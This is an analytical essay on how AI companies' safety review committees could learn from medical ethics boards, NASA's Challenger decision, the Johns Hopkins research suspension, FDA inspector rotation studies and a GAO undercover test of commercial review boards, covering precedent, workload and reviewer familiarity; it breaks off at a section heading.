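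The Oversight Board can also issue short summary decisions, which have no value as precedent, when Meta admits that it made a mistake about a post. Ethics boards make no such distinction, so a rushed approval at the end of a long meeting can influence later cases as much as a carefully argued one. A company's review committee could easily copy the Oversight Board by marking decisions made under unusual time pressure as having no value as precedent.

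The rule would settle fewer cases at an AI company than at the Oversight Board, which sees many similar posts, because a review committee will rarely have two models that are "substantially similar" in every way that matters.

### Decisions made because nobody could rule out a danger

AI companies have nonetheless begun to build up something like precedents. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a new, stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule that out as it had for every earlier model. It described the step as precautionary and provisional.

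Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company rated it High for biological and chemical risk while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. Other releases followed:

| Date | Model | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Level 3 protections, because Anthropic could not rule out the threshold |
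| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Level 3 protections kept |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Level 3 protections |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Level 2 protections |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High for cybersecurity, as a precaution |

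By February 2026 OpenAI had extended the argument from biology to a different danger. That May, it described the approach in general terms in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so its answer to one hard case became a stated practice within a year. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

Neither company publishes its deliberations, so this sequence does not prove that anyone reasoned from precedent. Later models were mostly more capable, and the same uncertain test results would lead to the same decision even without precedent. Haiku 4.5 is also a sign that Anthropic did not apply the stricter protections automatically. Still, once a company has built safeguards, reusing them takes less work than reopening the question, and staff who wanted weaker protection for a stronger model would have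 to explain why.

This habit is mostly good because it errs towards safety, but it could go wrong if people forget why it began. "We cannot rule it out" describes a gap in the evidence, and a committee that has accepted the phrase for five models in a row may stop trying to close the gap. A bigger concern is that a company may choose safeguards for a model that *might* be dangerous and then reuse them for one that clearly is. The committee would be following its precedent, but its original reason for thinking the safeguards adequate would no longer apply.

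### The Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a careful organisation can reason its way into a disaster like this. She examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of warning signs about its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints. On the unusually cold morning of the launch, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

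The engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had damaged one. They did tests and calculations, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When damage appeared again, they had an official decision to compare it with. Vaughan found the same sequence repeating: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, a decision to accept the risk, and another launch. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most people involved followed the rules, and each step looked reasonable compared with the one before.

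The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised how officials reasoned about safety margins. On one flight, a ring had eroded a third of the way through its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test had shown that a ring would fail only if the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood what controlled the depth of the erosion, so it could be deeper on the next flight.

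Past approvals also made it harder to object. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The engineers had to argue against risk assessments that they and their colleagues had signed for earlier flights, and they lacked the data to prove that this launch would be different.

Unlike NASA's decisions, the AI decisions of 2025 added protection when evidence was missing. A review committee is more likely to repeat NASA's mistake when it accepts a flaw in the safeguards. Suppose it approves a model whose safeguards fail against 1 per cent of test attacks, and each of the next four models has a failure rate 30 per cent higher than the one before. Each increase looks tolerable, but by the last model the failure rate has nearly tripled (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). A committee that compares each model with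 the original limit will notice this much sooner than one that compares it with the last approved model.

### Written reasons and expiry dates

Written reasons and expiry dates can interrupt this process. If a committee writes "acceptable because the failure rate is below 1 per cent", the next committee has a number to check, even if all the members have changed. An expiry date forces somebody to check it. OpenAI's framework contains part of this idea, since OpenAI says it documents why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

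NASA's history suggests that this will not be enough by itself. Its engineers wrote down their reasons at length. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, so someone had to deal with the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. A manager waived it every time, including for Challenger. Waivers had become routine, and extensions of an expiry date at an AI company could too if the people who made the first decision can grant them with a signature.

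A company could make renewal harder by asking someone who took no part in the original decision to argue that it should lapse. It should also decide in advance what happens if nobody acts by the renewal date. If the committee accepted a weakness in the safeguards, the permission should end on that date and the model should return to stricter limits. If the committee added protection because it could not rule out a danger, the company should start new tests on that date and keep the protection in place during them.

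## Johns Hopkins in 2001: what heavy workload did to review

A committee needs time to re-examine its old decisions. In 2001 US regulators found that the ethics boards at Johns Hopkins, a leading medical research university in Baltimore, had approved most studies without discussing them at a full meeting.

The regulators were investigating the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at the university's asthma centre. She had volunteered for a study of how deep breaths relax the airways, and researchers asked her to inhale hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug. She developed a cough, entered intensive care five days after the dose, and died on 2 June, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002), the student newspaper. One of the two volunteers who had inhaled the drug before her had coughed and been short of breath for eight days, but the researchers did not promptly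 tell the ethics board.

Federal officials spent three days at the university in July. They interviewed board members, read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to recordings of two meetings. On 19 July the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal regulator, suspended all federally funded research on people at the School of Medicine and six associated institutions. This halted about 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*.

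### How the boards approved studies

The university had two ethics boards at its School of Medicine and a third, which had approved the hexamethonium study, at the Bayview Medical Center. At all three, members sent in written comments on an application, a subcommittee reviewed it, and the full board later approved the subcommittee's decisions in a single vote. For example, FDA (2001) inspectors found that 12 Bayview members approved 41 items at once in January 2000, including new studies, renewals and amendments. The minutes mention a discussion of one study, but that discussion is not on the recording of the meeting.

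Some members had noticed problems with the hexamethonium study. Two asked in writing whether the researchers needed the FDA's permission to use the drug. Another asked how old the chemical was and how the researchers would test its strength, and a fourth asked why they had chosen the dose. The inspectors found no record that anyone sent these questions to the researcher. Six members noted that they had not received the consent form.

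Hopkins accepted part of the criticism. Its own inquiry had concluded that the board lacked enough evidence that the inhaled drug was safe and should not have approved the consent form. But the university disputed the finding about full meetings, arguing that its screening process identified every relevant issue beforehand. The Office for Human Research Protections rejected this argument on 22 July. It found that Hopkins was using subcommittees to replace the full board's review of most studies, though it did not object to subcommittees themselves.

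The office also admitted that it had read the university's written procedures and an earlier report without realising how few new studies the full boards discussed. It found out only by interviewing members and listening to the recordings. Anyone who judges an AI company's review committee by its published policy could make the same mistake.

### What workload can and cannot explain

American rules at the time required boards to review every ongoing study at least once a year. If the three boards had shared the 2,400 studies equally, each would have had 800 renewals a year. English boards consider about six studies in four hours, or 40 minutes each. At that pace, 800 renewals would take 533 hours a year, or more than ten hours a week, not counting new studies. This rough estimate is too high, because renewals are usually quicker than first reviews and one experienced member could approve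 some low-risk studies alone. But even at ten minutes each, the renewals would take 133 hours a year.

The regulator thought that the School of Medicine's boards were overburdened and that the school did too much research for two boards to review. It did not say this about Bayview's board, which had approved the study in which Roche died. That board may have been just as busy, since it approved 41 items in one vote, but the regulator's letter does not establish that overwork led to Roche's death.

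| What went wrong | Could workload explain it? |
|---|---|
| The School of Medicine had no minutes for 18 of its last 21 meetings | Largely; the regulator thought it had too few staff |
| Full boards did not discuss most studies | Partly; this saved time, but Hopkins also defended it as good practice |
| Members' questions about the drug apparently never reached the researcher | Possibly; the board had a procedure for forwarding questions but did not always follow it |
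| Neither the board nor the researchers found published evidence that the drug could damage lungs | Only for the board; the regulator said a routine search would have found it |
| The board and the researcher thought the study did not need the FDA's permission | Probably not; they thought the rule did not cover a study of basic physiology |
| The researchers changed the drug solution without approval and did not promptly report the first volunteer's symptoms | No; this happened after the board's decision |

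*How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001) gives the university's reasoning about the FDA's permission. The board and the researcher shared that mistake, so it could easily have survived a longer meeting. A full discussion might still have saved Roche, because the board did not know that the researchers were using a chemical labeled for laboratory use only. The member who asked about the chemical's age could have found this out with one more question.

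### Too much, too quickly

Other American ethics boards had heavy workloads too. Three years earlier, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had warned that the country's boards reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), investigators visited boards at six large medical centres and gathered information from about 75 boards in all. At the six centres, the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42 per cent in five years. A typical meeting lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 fast-track reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants.

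That makes 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 1 minute 40 seconds each. Even if a board had spent the whole meeting on the new studies, each study would have received just over eight minutes, about a fifth of the English average.

The investigators did not audit the boards' decisions or claim that participants were suffering widespread harm. Two professional bodies called some of the report's wording alarmist. Nearly two years later, in the year before Roche died, the inspector general found that the government had carried out few of the recommended reforms, as CancerNetwork reported.

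The inspector general also asked board officials how they knew they were protecting participants. They almost always answered that they had heard of few serious problems or complaints. Hopkins could have given the same answer until June 2001.

In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services bring experts together to look for ways to measure whether boards protect people. It suggested auditing meetings, giving boards invented applications to review, and surveying participants. At the resulting webinar, an FDA lawyer acknowledged that no validated measures existed (Office for Human Research Protections and FDA, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024).

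Luke Gelinas, who chairs a commercial ethics board, explained at the webinar that counting injuries would not measure the quality of review, because a study may or may not harm participants whether the board reviewed it well or badly. Without a measure of quality, researchers can show what busy boards leave out, but they cannot work out how many studies a board can handle before its decisions get worse.

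### How overload changes a decision

Busy boards leave more of the decision to one or two readers. Recordings show that even in less hurried meetings, a primary reviewer's summary can narrow the discussion. Some of the boards the inspector general studied had little or no discussion unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. When none did, the other members' knowledge had almost no effect on the decision, however carefully the institution had chosen those members.

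Overloaded members may also focus on whatever they can check quickly. In a companion report on ongoing studies, the HHS Office of Inspector General described one board that received an average of 200 reports of harm a month. The reports seldom included the number of patients taking part, so a board could not tell whether three heart attacks were alarming or expected. One official counted 53 reports at two meetings, and none led to any change. When boards in the study did act on a report, they usually reworded the risks on the consent form. They could do that in a few minutes, but they lacked the data to reassess the risk itself. This is weak evidence that attention to consent forms displaces attention to risk, and at Bayview several members had not even seen the form. But a hurried committee at an AI company might similarly correct the description of a risk in a model's safety report without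 asking whether the company should accept that risk.

The third effect is approval by default. A member who wants to stop one study in a block vote has to interrupt the meeting and ask the board to take it off the list. If everyone is tired and nobody objects, every study passes. Suppose that 2 per cent of items contain a serious flaw. The chance that a list of 41 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴¹ ≈ 0.56

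The members would then be approving a list that probably includes a seriously flawed study, although each study on it is very likely to be fine. Renewals are especially prone to this. One board member told the inspector general's staff that he looked through the renewals during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had.

### A trial of screening applications first

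If a committee has too little time, somebody could deal with the simple problems before it meets. The Health Research Authority tried this in England in 2013 by assigning an "ethics officer" to each of six boards. The officer read each application, discussed likely objections with the applicant and could tell the board what changes the applicant had agreed to make. The authority hoped that boards would then approve more studies immediately instead of asking for a revised application. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) compared the six boards with 18 similar boards that had no ethics officer.

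| | Six boards with an officer, 2012 → 2013 | Eighteen boards without, 2012 → 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first review | 32.7% → 32.8% | 29.4% → 26.2% |
| Sent back for changes or answers | 57.3% → 57.3% | 63.3% → 68.6% |
| Average days to a final decision | 33.3 → 32.0 | 32.6 → 32.9 |

The boards with officers did slightly better, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The scheme also did not run as planned. In 31 of the 100 applications with full records, the officer and the applicant never spoke before the meeting. Officers could not correct applications before the board saw them, so the board still had to deal with faulty paperwork. A screener who could send incomplete files back might save more time.

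The trial measured only approvals and speed, so it cannot show whether the officers improved the boards' decisions. A board that asks for changes more often may be fussy or may be catching real dangers. The officers found an average of 4.7 problems per application, and the boards nearly always agreed with the points that officers raised with them. But the boards recorded about as many problems per application with officers as before, and nobody checked whether either group had missed something serious.

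Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that boards considering more than five studies per meeting took two days longer on average to reach a final decision, but that the number of studies had no significant effect on what they decided. This is reassuring about boards with a normal load. It provides little evidence about overload, because the boards in the trial considered about five applications per meeting on average, while the American boards had 18 new studies plus dozens of other items.

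### Testing time at AI companies

Journalists have reported similar time pressure at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, instead of the months they had once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

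These newspaper reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and they concern testing rather than the committee's reading and discussion. Faster tests also aren't necessarily worse. But a committee cannot make up for missing tests by reading more carefully. The Bayview board had no animal data on inhaled hexamethonium and did not ask for any.

The time available also depends on how often a company releases models. Anthropic launched models on 22 May, 5 August, 29 September, 15 October and 24 November 2025, and on 5 February 2026. These launches were an average of 52 days apart, a rate of about seven a year.

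Anthropic did not use a committee vote for these decisions under its 2025 policy, so the following estimate is for an imaginary company that releases models at the same rate. It assumes that:

- committee members have other jobs and give the committee four hours a week for 46 weeks, or 184 hours a year;
- each release comes with 200 pages of reports, which take ten hours to read;
- members spend another five hours checking the answers to their questions and five hours in meetings.

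Seven releases would take each member 140 hours a year, or about three quarters of the time available. But the committee may also have to review each model during training and again before staff use it. If each of those reviews took ten hours, the total would rise to 280 hours, and each member would need to give about six hours a week instead of four.

Timing is a bigger difficulty than the yearly total, because a committee can have enough hours over the year and still be badly rushed whenever it has a decision to make. At four hours a week, a member needs five weeks for a 20-hour review. Two of Anthropic's launches were 16 days apart, so the imaginary committee would have to start on one model before finishing the other. If the reports arrived a week before launch, every member would have to spend half of that working week on them.

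The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Small updates may need much less reading, and a full-time committee would have plenty of time. Companies could replace these figures with their own by recording how many hours members spend on each model and how much of the file they read before voting.

### Whether more time improves review

More time does not guarantee better review. At one medical centre the inspector general's staff visited, a meeting lasted almost six hours, and by the end several members were visibly hurrying to finish.

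After the suspension, the Johns Hopkins boards had to discuss most of the halted studies individually at full meetings. In October 2001 the Office for Human Research Protections described what happened at some of these meetings. The chairs of the School of Medicine's boards often dominated the discussion and assumed that a study was well designed because another body had reviewed it. One board considered cancer trials without a cancer specialist present. A member who thought a consent form was inaccurate said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". In one case, a board approved a study that a researcher from outside the board had added to the end of the agenda, although that researcher was apparently the only person there who had read the documents.

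However, these boards are a poor test of the effect of more time. They had to review hundreds of halted studies while patients and colleagues waited, and the School of Medicine's boards met on most working days in late July. They discussed each study more, but probably under more pressure as well. The Bayview board worked under the same new rules, and the regulator praised the quality of its reviews.

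Over the next year, the School of Medicine went beyond longer meetings. By August 2002, it had four boards instead of two, more staff, new procedures and regular training, and the Office for Human Research Protections had lifted its remaining restrictions. The office found the system much better, but because Hopkins made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the lighter workload.

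Extra time is most useful when members use it to get answers. A company could require written answers to all members' questions before the committee votes, a rule that would have delayed the hexamethonium study. It would also need to keep the launch date from cutting that time short. In England, the 60-day limit for a board's decision pauses while applicants answer questions or revise their study. An AI company could similarly postpone the launch by a day for each day the product team takes to reply.

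## Inspectors who return to the same plant: what rotation changes

A committee with plenty of time can still grow too comfortable with the people it reviews. The usual remedy is to replace members regularly, but hardly anyone has tested whether this changes what ethics boards decide. Nicholls and colleagues sorted the outcomes in the 198 studies they reviewed into 19 themes, which include training, cost and the number of applications, but not how long members serve. *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, a survey of 55 board directors, also notes that little systematic research exists on how American boards work.

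The remaining evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare the decisions of boards that rotate their members with those of boards that don't. Some Canadian community members needed time to become confident, Stark believes that high turnover makes boards less consistent, and temporary members of FDA committees followed earlier votes more often than regular members did. Better measurements come from outside ethics review, where researchers have followed inspectors and auditors who return to the same site.

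### How long ethics board members serve

England loosely limits how long members can serve on one board. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect in April, members serve for up to five years and can then serve five more. After ten years, they must move to a different board to continue, but they can return to the old one after a year away. A member who becomes chair starts a new, renewable five-year term. Under this wording, someone who became chair in their tenth year could stay on the same board for almost twenty years.

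The ten-year limit probably affects few people. The Health Research Authority (2026) had about 900 volunteers on 64 boards, or 14 per board, and a turnover of 20 per cent a year. If all members were equally likely to leave each year, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, would last ten years. The share may be higher if some members are less likely to leave than others. The authority can also extend a second term when a board is short of members or expertise, or needs stability because many newcomers have joined at once.

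American boards have no federal limit, either in the Common Rule's section on *IRB membership* (2020) or in the FDA's equivalent in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Institutions therefore set their own terms:

- Rutgers' *IRB Membership Appointment* (2024) gives members one-year terms, which the university can renew.
- The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives them three years, renewable without limit, according to UNMC's *IRB Member Selection and Appointment*.
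- Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs appoint members for up to three years, with no maximum number of terms, and can reappoint the chair indefinitely. These rules appear in AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2019), a guide from an organisation that accredits research institutions.

Some people serve on boards for a long time. Brian Butcher, a retired professor of medicine, writes in *Community Member's Perspective* (2020) that he had served on them for 25 years as a scientist before joining another as a community member.

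Renewable terms allow a board to replace members but, unlike rotation, don't require it. At Nebraska, the board's own chairs and vice-chairs decide whether to offer a member another term. A committee with one-year terms can therefore keep the same members indefinitely.

### Inspections of medical device plants

The best evidence about familiarity comes from *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017). The researchers studied the FDA's inspections of medical device plants, normally held every two years. An inspector's findings lead to no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action by the FDA. The researchers linked 4,767 inspections at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006 to 2,863 product recalls.

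They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of an event over time. The event was a recall, and the main factor was how many times the inspector had already visited the plant. The model also accounted for the plant's earlier recalls, the number of products it made and how risky those products were.

When an inspector was new to a plant, a good result predicted a 31 per cent lower risk of a recall than a bad one, according to *A fresh set of eyes* (Indiana University, Medical Xpress, 2017). When the inspector had been there before, the result did not predict recall risk.

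The recall rate also rose with each visit by the same inspector, whatever the inspection's result. Compared with the rate after a first visit, the rate at similar plants was 21 per cent higher after a second visit and 57 per cent higher after a third. The third-visit figure is the least certain, because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

Familiar inspectors did not seem to be more lenient. In the study's online appendix, an inspector's history with a plant had no measurable effect on whether a visit led to official action. Inspectors gave about as many bad results as before, but those results no longer predicted which plants would have recalls. This is worrying for review committees, because a company that tracked only its committee's approval rate would not notice a similar decline in accuracy.

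The FDA did not assign inspectors at random, so it might have sent the same people back to the most troublesome plants. However, a plant's previous result and recent recalls did not predict how familiar its inspector was, although plants that made devices needing the FDA's strictest approval did tend to get more familiar inspectors. The effect also remained when the researchers compared visits by the same inspector. Some hidden difference between plants could still explain part of the effect.

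Recalls are an imperfect measure too, since an honest company may withdraw faulty products that a careless one leaves on sale. But they have an advantage over counts of the violations inspectors find, because a fall in those counts could mean either that the plant has improved or that the inspector has stopped looking hard.

### Returning after somebody else

Ball and colleagues considered two remedies for the FDA, never sending an inspector back to the same plant or not sending the same inspector twice in a row. They estimated that never sending inspectors back would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). That is $8,000 per recall avoided. Ball thought the agency had enough inspectors to do it. The estimate comes from their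 model, not from a trial in which some plants got new inspectors and others kept their old ones.

Ball said that never returning would bring the most benefit, but the appendix contains a result that favours the milder remedy. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were by the person who had made the previous inspection. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between. When the researchers separated the two kinds of visit, the model's coefficients were 0.20 for consecutive visits and −0.51 for the others. These convert to changes in the recall rate as follows:

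consecutive visit: e^0.20 ≈ 1.22, or 22 per cent higher

return after a colleague: e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60, or 40 per cent lower

The harm seems to come from unbroken contact rather than from knowing the plant, since inspectors did badly only when they returned without a colleague's visit in between. An inspector's earlier knowledge may even help after a colleague has inspected the plant. The colleague might have found a problem that corrected the first inspector's assumptions, or the plant's managers might have been less sure what to expect. These explanations are guesses, because the study did not observe what anyone did during a visit. The 423 visits are also modest evidence for a reduction as large as 40 per cent.

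### Auditors in clothing and toy factories

Big brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before.

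Factories might have improved between audits, so the researchers compared each factory with itself and accounted for whether an audit was its second, third or later one. They also counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere. But they had no equivalent of the device recalls, so they could not confirm that the returning auditors had missed real problems.

The two studies also differ on the effects of familiarity. Returning factory auditors reported fewer faults, whereas returning device inspectors were about as strict as before but less accurate. Strictness is therefore an unreliable sign of whether reviewers have become too familiar with the people they review.

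Short and colleagues give several reasons why familiarity might make auditors less thorough. An auditor can pursue only a limited number of issues in one visit, and tends to return to those that mattered last time. Auditors may also come to like the managers, see problems from their side and give them the benefit of the doubt. In the worst cases, managers who know an auditor well may feel able to offer a bribe. Siemsen, who co-wrote the device study, suggests that managers who know the inspector may also relax their own standards.

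Most of this could happen at an AI company without any dishonesty. Suppose the same reviewer has handled a product team's last three models, and always asks about biological weapons but never about stolen passwords. The team will prepare thorough answers about biological weapons for its fourth model. The reviewer will find the file impressive, and neither side will notice that nobody has examined the risk of stolen passwords.

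### What experienced people know

The factory audits give some idea of how much is lost when newcomers replace experienced inspectors. Teams found more violations when their longest-serving member had been with the auditing company for longer, and when members had taken more of its training courses. Managers at the company told the researchers that auditors learn "tricks of the trade", such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit.

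The benefit shrinks with time. In teams with nobody over 30, the model implies that the longest-serving member's first year added about 6 per cent to the number of violations found, and the sixth year about 3 per cent. A company that replaces a five-year member with a beginner therefore loses more of this benefit than one that replaces a ten-year member with a five-year one.

The device inspectors did not show the same benefit, since their experience at other plants had almost no effect on recalls. But in both studies, repeated visits to one site seemed to do harm that general experience did not. This is a reason to keep experienced reviewers and change what they review.

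In a separate 2016 paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach and when the auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. The evidence also doesn't favour reviewers who keep their distance for its own sake, and a reviewer who is new to a team can still help it.

### Company auditors and directors

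Financial auditors face the same trade-off, and American and European law handle it differently. American law makes the partner who leads a listed company's audit step down after five years, but the same firm can continue indefinitely. European Union law generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. A new firm has less reason to defend the figures its predecessor approved, but it knows less about the business. Studies of mandatory firm changes have had mixed results, so they give an AI company little reason to replace its whole committee at once.

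Company directors are a closer match for committee members, because they meet and decide as a group. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that companies' value and accounting performance rose with the board's length of service up to a point and then fell. The quality of takeovers, financial reporting and decisions about the chief executive's pay followed the same pattern. They interpret this to mean that directors learn on the job at first but later become entrenched. The peak came at about nine years, according to Chief Executive's *Why 9 Years Is a Lucky Number for Board Director Tenure*, which describes an early draft covering 2,158 large American companies from 1998 to 2010.

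The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, since a struggling company might replace its directors or find that nobody wants to join. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly, which changes the board's average length of service at a time nobody chose. Share prices tended to rise when the death moved the average towards the best level and to fall when it moved the average away from it.

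This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of companies, but it concerns profit and share prices. A director who has become too close to management may harm shareholders in ways that have no parallel on a safety committee. The nine-year figure is even less transferable, because a director might see the same kinds of decision for a decade, whereas an AI reviewer's technical knowledge could be out of date within two years. The general pattern of learning followed by entrenchment is more likely to hold, perhaps on a shorter timescale.

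### How quickly a committee forgets

Rotation also quickly removes the members who remember why the committee made its past decisions and what those precedents depended on.

Suppose a committee of nine has staggered, non-renewable three-year terms, so three members leave each year. If the committee makes an important decision just after its yearly change of members, six of the nine who made it will still be there after one year, three after two years and none after three.

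Now suppose that the committee has one-year terms and that each member has a 70 per cent chance of reappointment. The expected number remaining after *t* years is:

9 × 0.7^*t*

This gives 6.3, 4.4 and 3.1 after one, two and three years. This committee remembers more, although its terms are only a third as long.

| Arrangement for nine members | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
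|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year terms, staggered, no renewal | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Three-year terms that all end together, no renewal | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One-year terms, 70% reappointed | 6.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| One-year terms, 95% reappointed | 8.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| English turnover, 20% a year | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The second row assumes that the decision came at the start of the members' terms. It shows the danger of ending everyone's term together: the committee keeps its full memory for almost three years, then loses all of it in a day. Bournemouth University avoids this by allowing no more than half of its ethics committee's academic members to leave at once, and it may ask some to stay an extra year.

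The rows for one-year terms show that turnover depends less on the length of a term than on how often members are reappointed. With 70 per cent reappointment, an average of 2.7 members leave each year, almost the same as the three who leave under staggered terms. But with one-year terms, someone chooses which members leave, rather than a fixed schedule determining it. This matters for a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members have one-year terms.

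These averages weight all nine members' memories equally, but some are often more useful than others. If only one member understood why a safeguard was adequate, the committee needs that person. The chance that they are still there after two years is 3 in 9 (33 per cent) under staggered terms and 0.7² (49 per cent) under one-year terms. After three years, the chances are zero and 34 per cent.

In a committee whose size and turnover stay constant, the same table gives the number of members with at least that much experience. *An argument for registers for research ethics committee members*, a post by the Australian consultancy AHRECS, suggests that most people need at least three years to become comfortable in the role, though it opposes open-ended appointments. If that is right, a committee with three-year terms and no renewal would lose all its members just as they became comfortable. With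 70 per cent reappointment, about three of the nine would have passed the three-year mark. The three-year figure is an opinion based on practice, and a full-time employee might learn the job faster than a volunteer who attends once a month.

### Members, the chair or the reviewer

A company that worries about familiarity can change the committee's members, its chair, or the member who leads the review of each product team's models. Each option breaks different relationships and loses different kinds of knowledge.

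| What changes | What it could prevent | What it could cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A whole committee becoming set in its ways | Memory of past decisions and skill in reviewing | Huang and Hilary, on directors |
| Chair | One person controlling the agenda for years | Skill in running meetings | None of these studies |
| Lead reviewer for each team | A reviewer and a team growing used to each other | Detailed knowledge of that team's work | Ball and colleagues; Short and colleagues |

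The inspector and auditor studies cover the last option. An FDA inspector who stops visiting one plant still works for the agency and takes their skill to another. The English rule for ethics boards similarly moves members to a different board after ten years instead of ending their service. By contrast, a company that removes a good reviewer from its committee loses the reviewer's useful experience along with the unwanted familiarity.

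None of these studies measured what happens when a committee changes its chair. The effect could be large, since a single remark by a chair shifted the scores of a whole panel in the NIH experiment. A new chair might also ask for the reasons behind habits the old one started. But this is an inference from how meetings work. Under the English rules, chairs can also stay longer than any other member.

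Changing the lead reviewer would probably help an AI company less than changing inspectors helps the FDA. A new inspector doesn't know the people at the plant, whereas a new lead reviewer may already be friendly with the product team. The other committee members will also have seen the team's earlier models, and they will still vote. The change mainly affects the opening summary, though that can shape the rest of the discussion.

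Rotating the lead reviewer would at least be easy to arrange. Suppose a company releases seven models a year, all from the same team, and three committee members know enough about cyberattacks to lead a review. If they take turns, each leads a review about every five months, and the other two lead the reviews in between. At the device plants, this pattern was associated with fewer recalls. With only one qualified member, the company would need an outside specialist to lead every other review.

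The previous lead reviewer would still be on the committee to answer questions, so little knowledge would be lost. The new lead should read the file and write down some concerns before looking at the previous lead's notes. Otherwise, the new lead may follow the notes and focus on the same places as last time.

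## A fictitious medical device and a Taser drone: boards that depend on the organisations they review

Rotation can separate a reviewer from a familiar product team, but the replacement usually depends on the same company for income. Commercial ethics boards have a milder version of this problem, because they earn fees from the applicants they review. In 2008 undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether such boards would approve a dangerous study.

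### One gel and three boards

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, presented the results of his team's investigation to Congress. The investigators, who had no medical training, invented a company with a mailbox for an office, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel called Adhesiabloc that would supposedly help women heal after abdominal surgery. They assembled the study plan from material on the internet, kept parts of it vague, and falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), a transcript of the hearing, adds that the surgeon was to leave the room before an assistant poured a litre of gel into the patient's abdomen. The investigators had based the plan on a real study of a product that the FDA withdrew after patients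 died.

They sent the application to three commercial boards. Coast IRB, in Colorado, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, then voted 7–0 to approve the study. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe". One doctor on the board had asked whether the FDA had really cleared it, but told his colleagues that the answer would not affect his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted yes without reading the full plan. Nobody asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the application.

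The second board's staff thought the application was so bad that they would not pass it to the members. They wanted the results of the animal tests, and their manager worried that the gel could cause a fatal infection. A member of the third board said its members voted unanimously to reject the study, which he or she called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The members asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place, and how the company would choose the surgeons.

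None of the three boards questioned the researcher's CV or medical licence. The licence was dated 1990, although Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years.

### Did the fee buy the approval?

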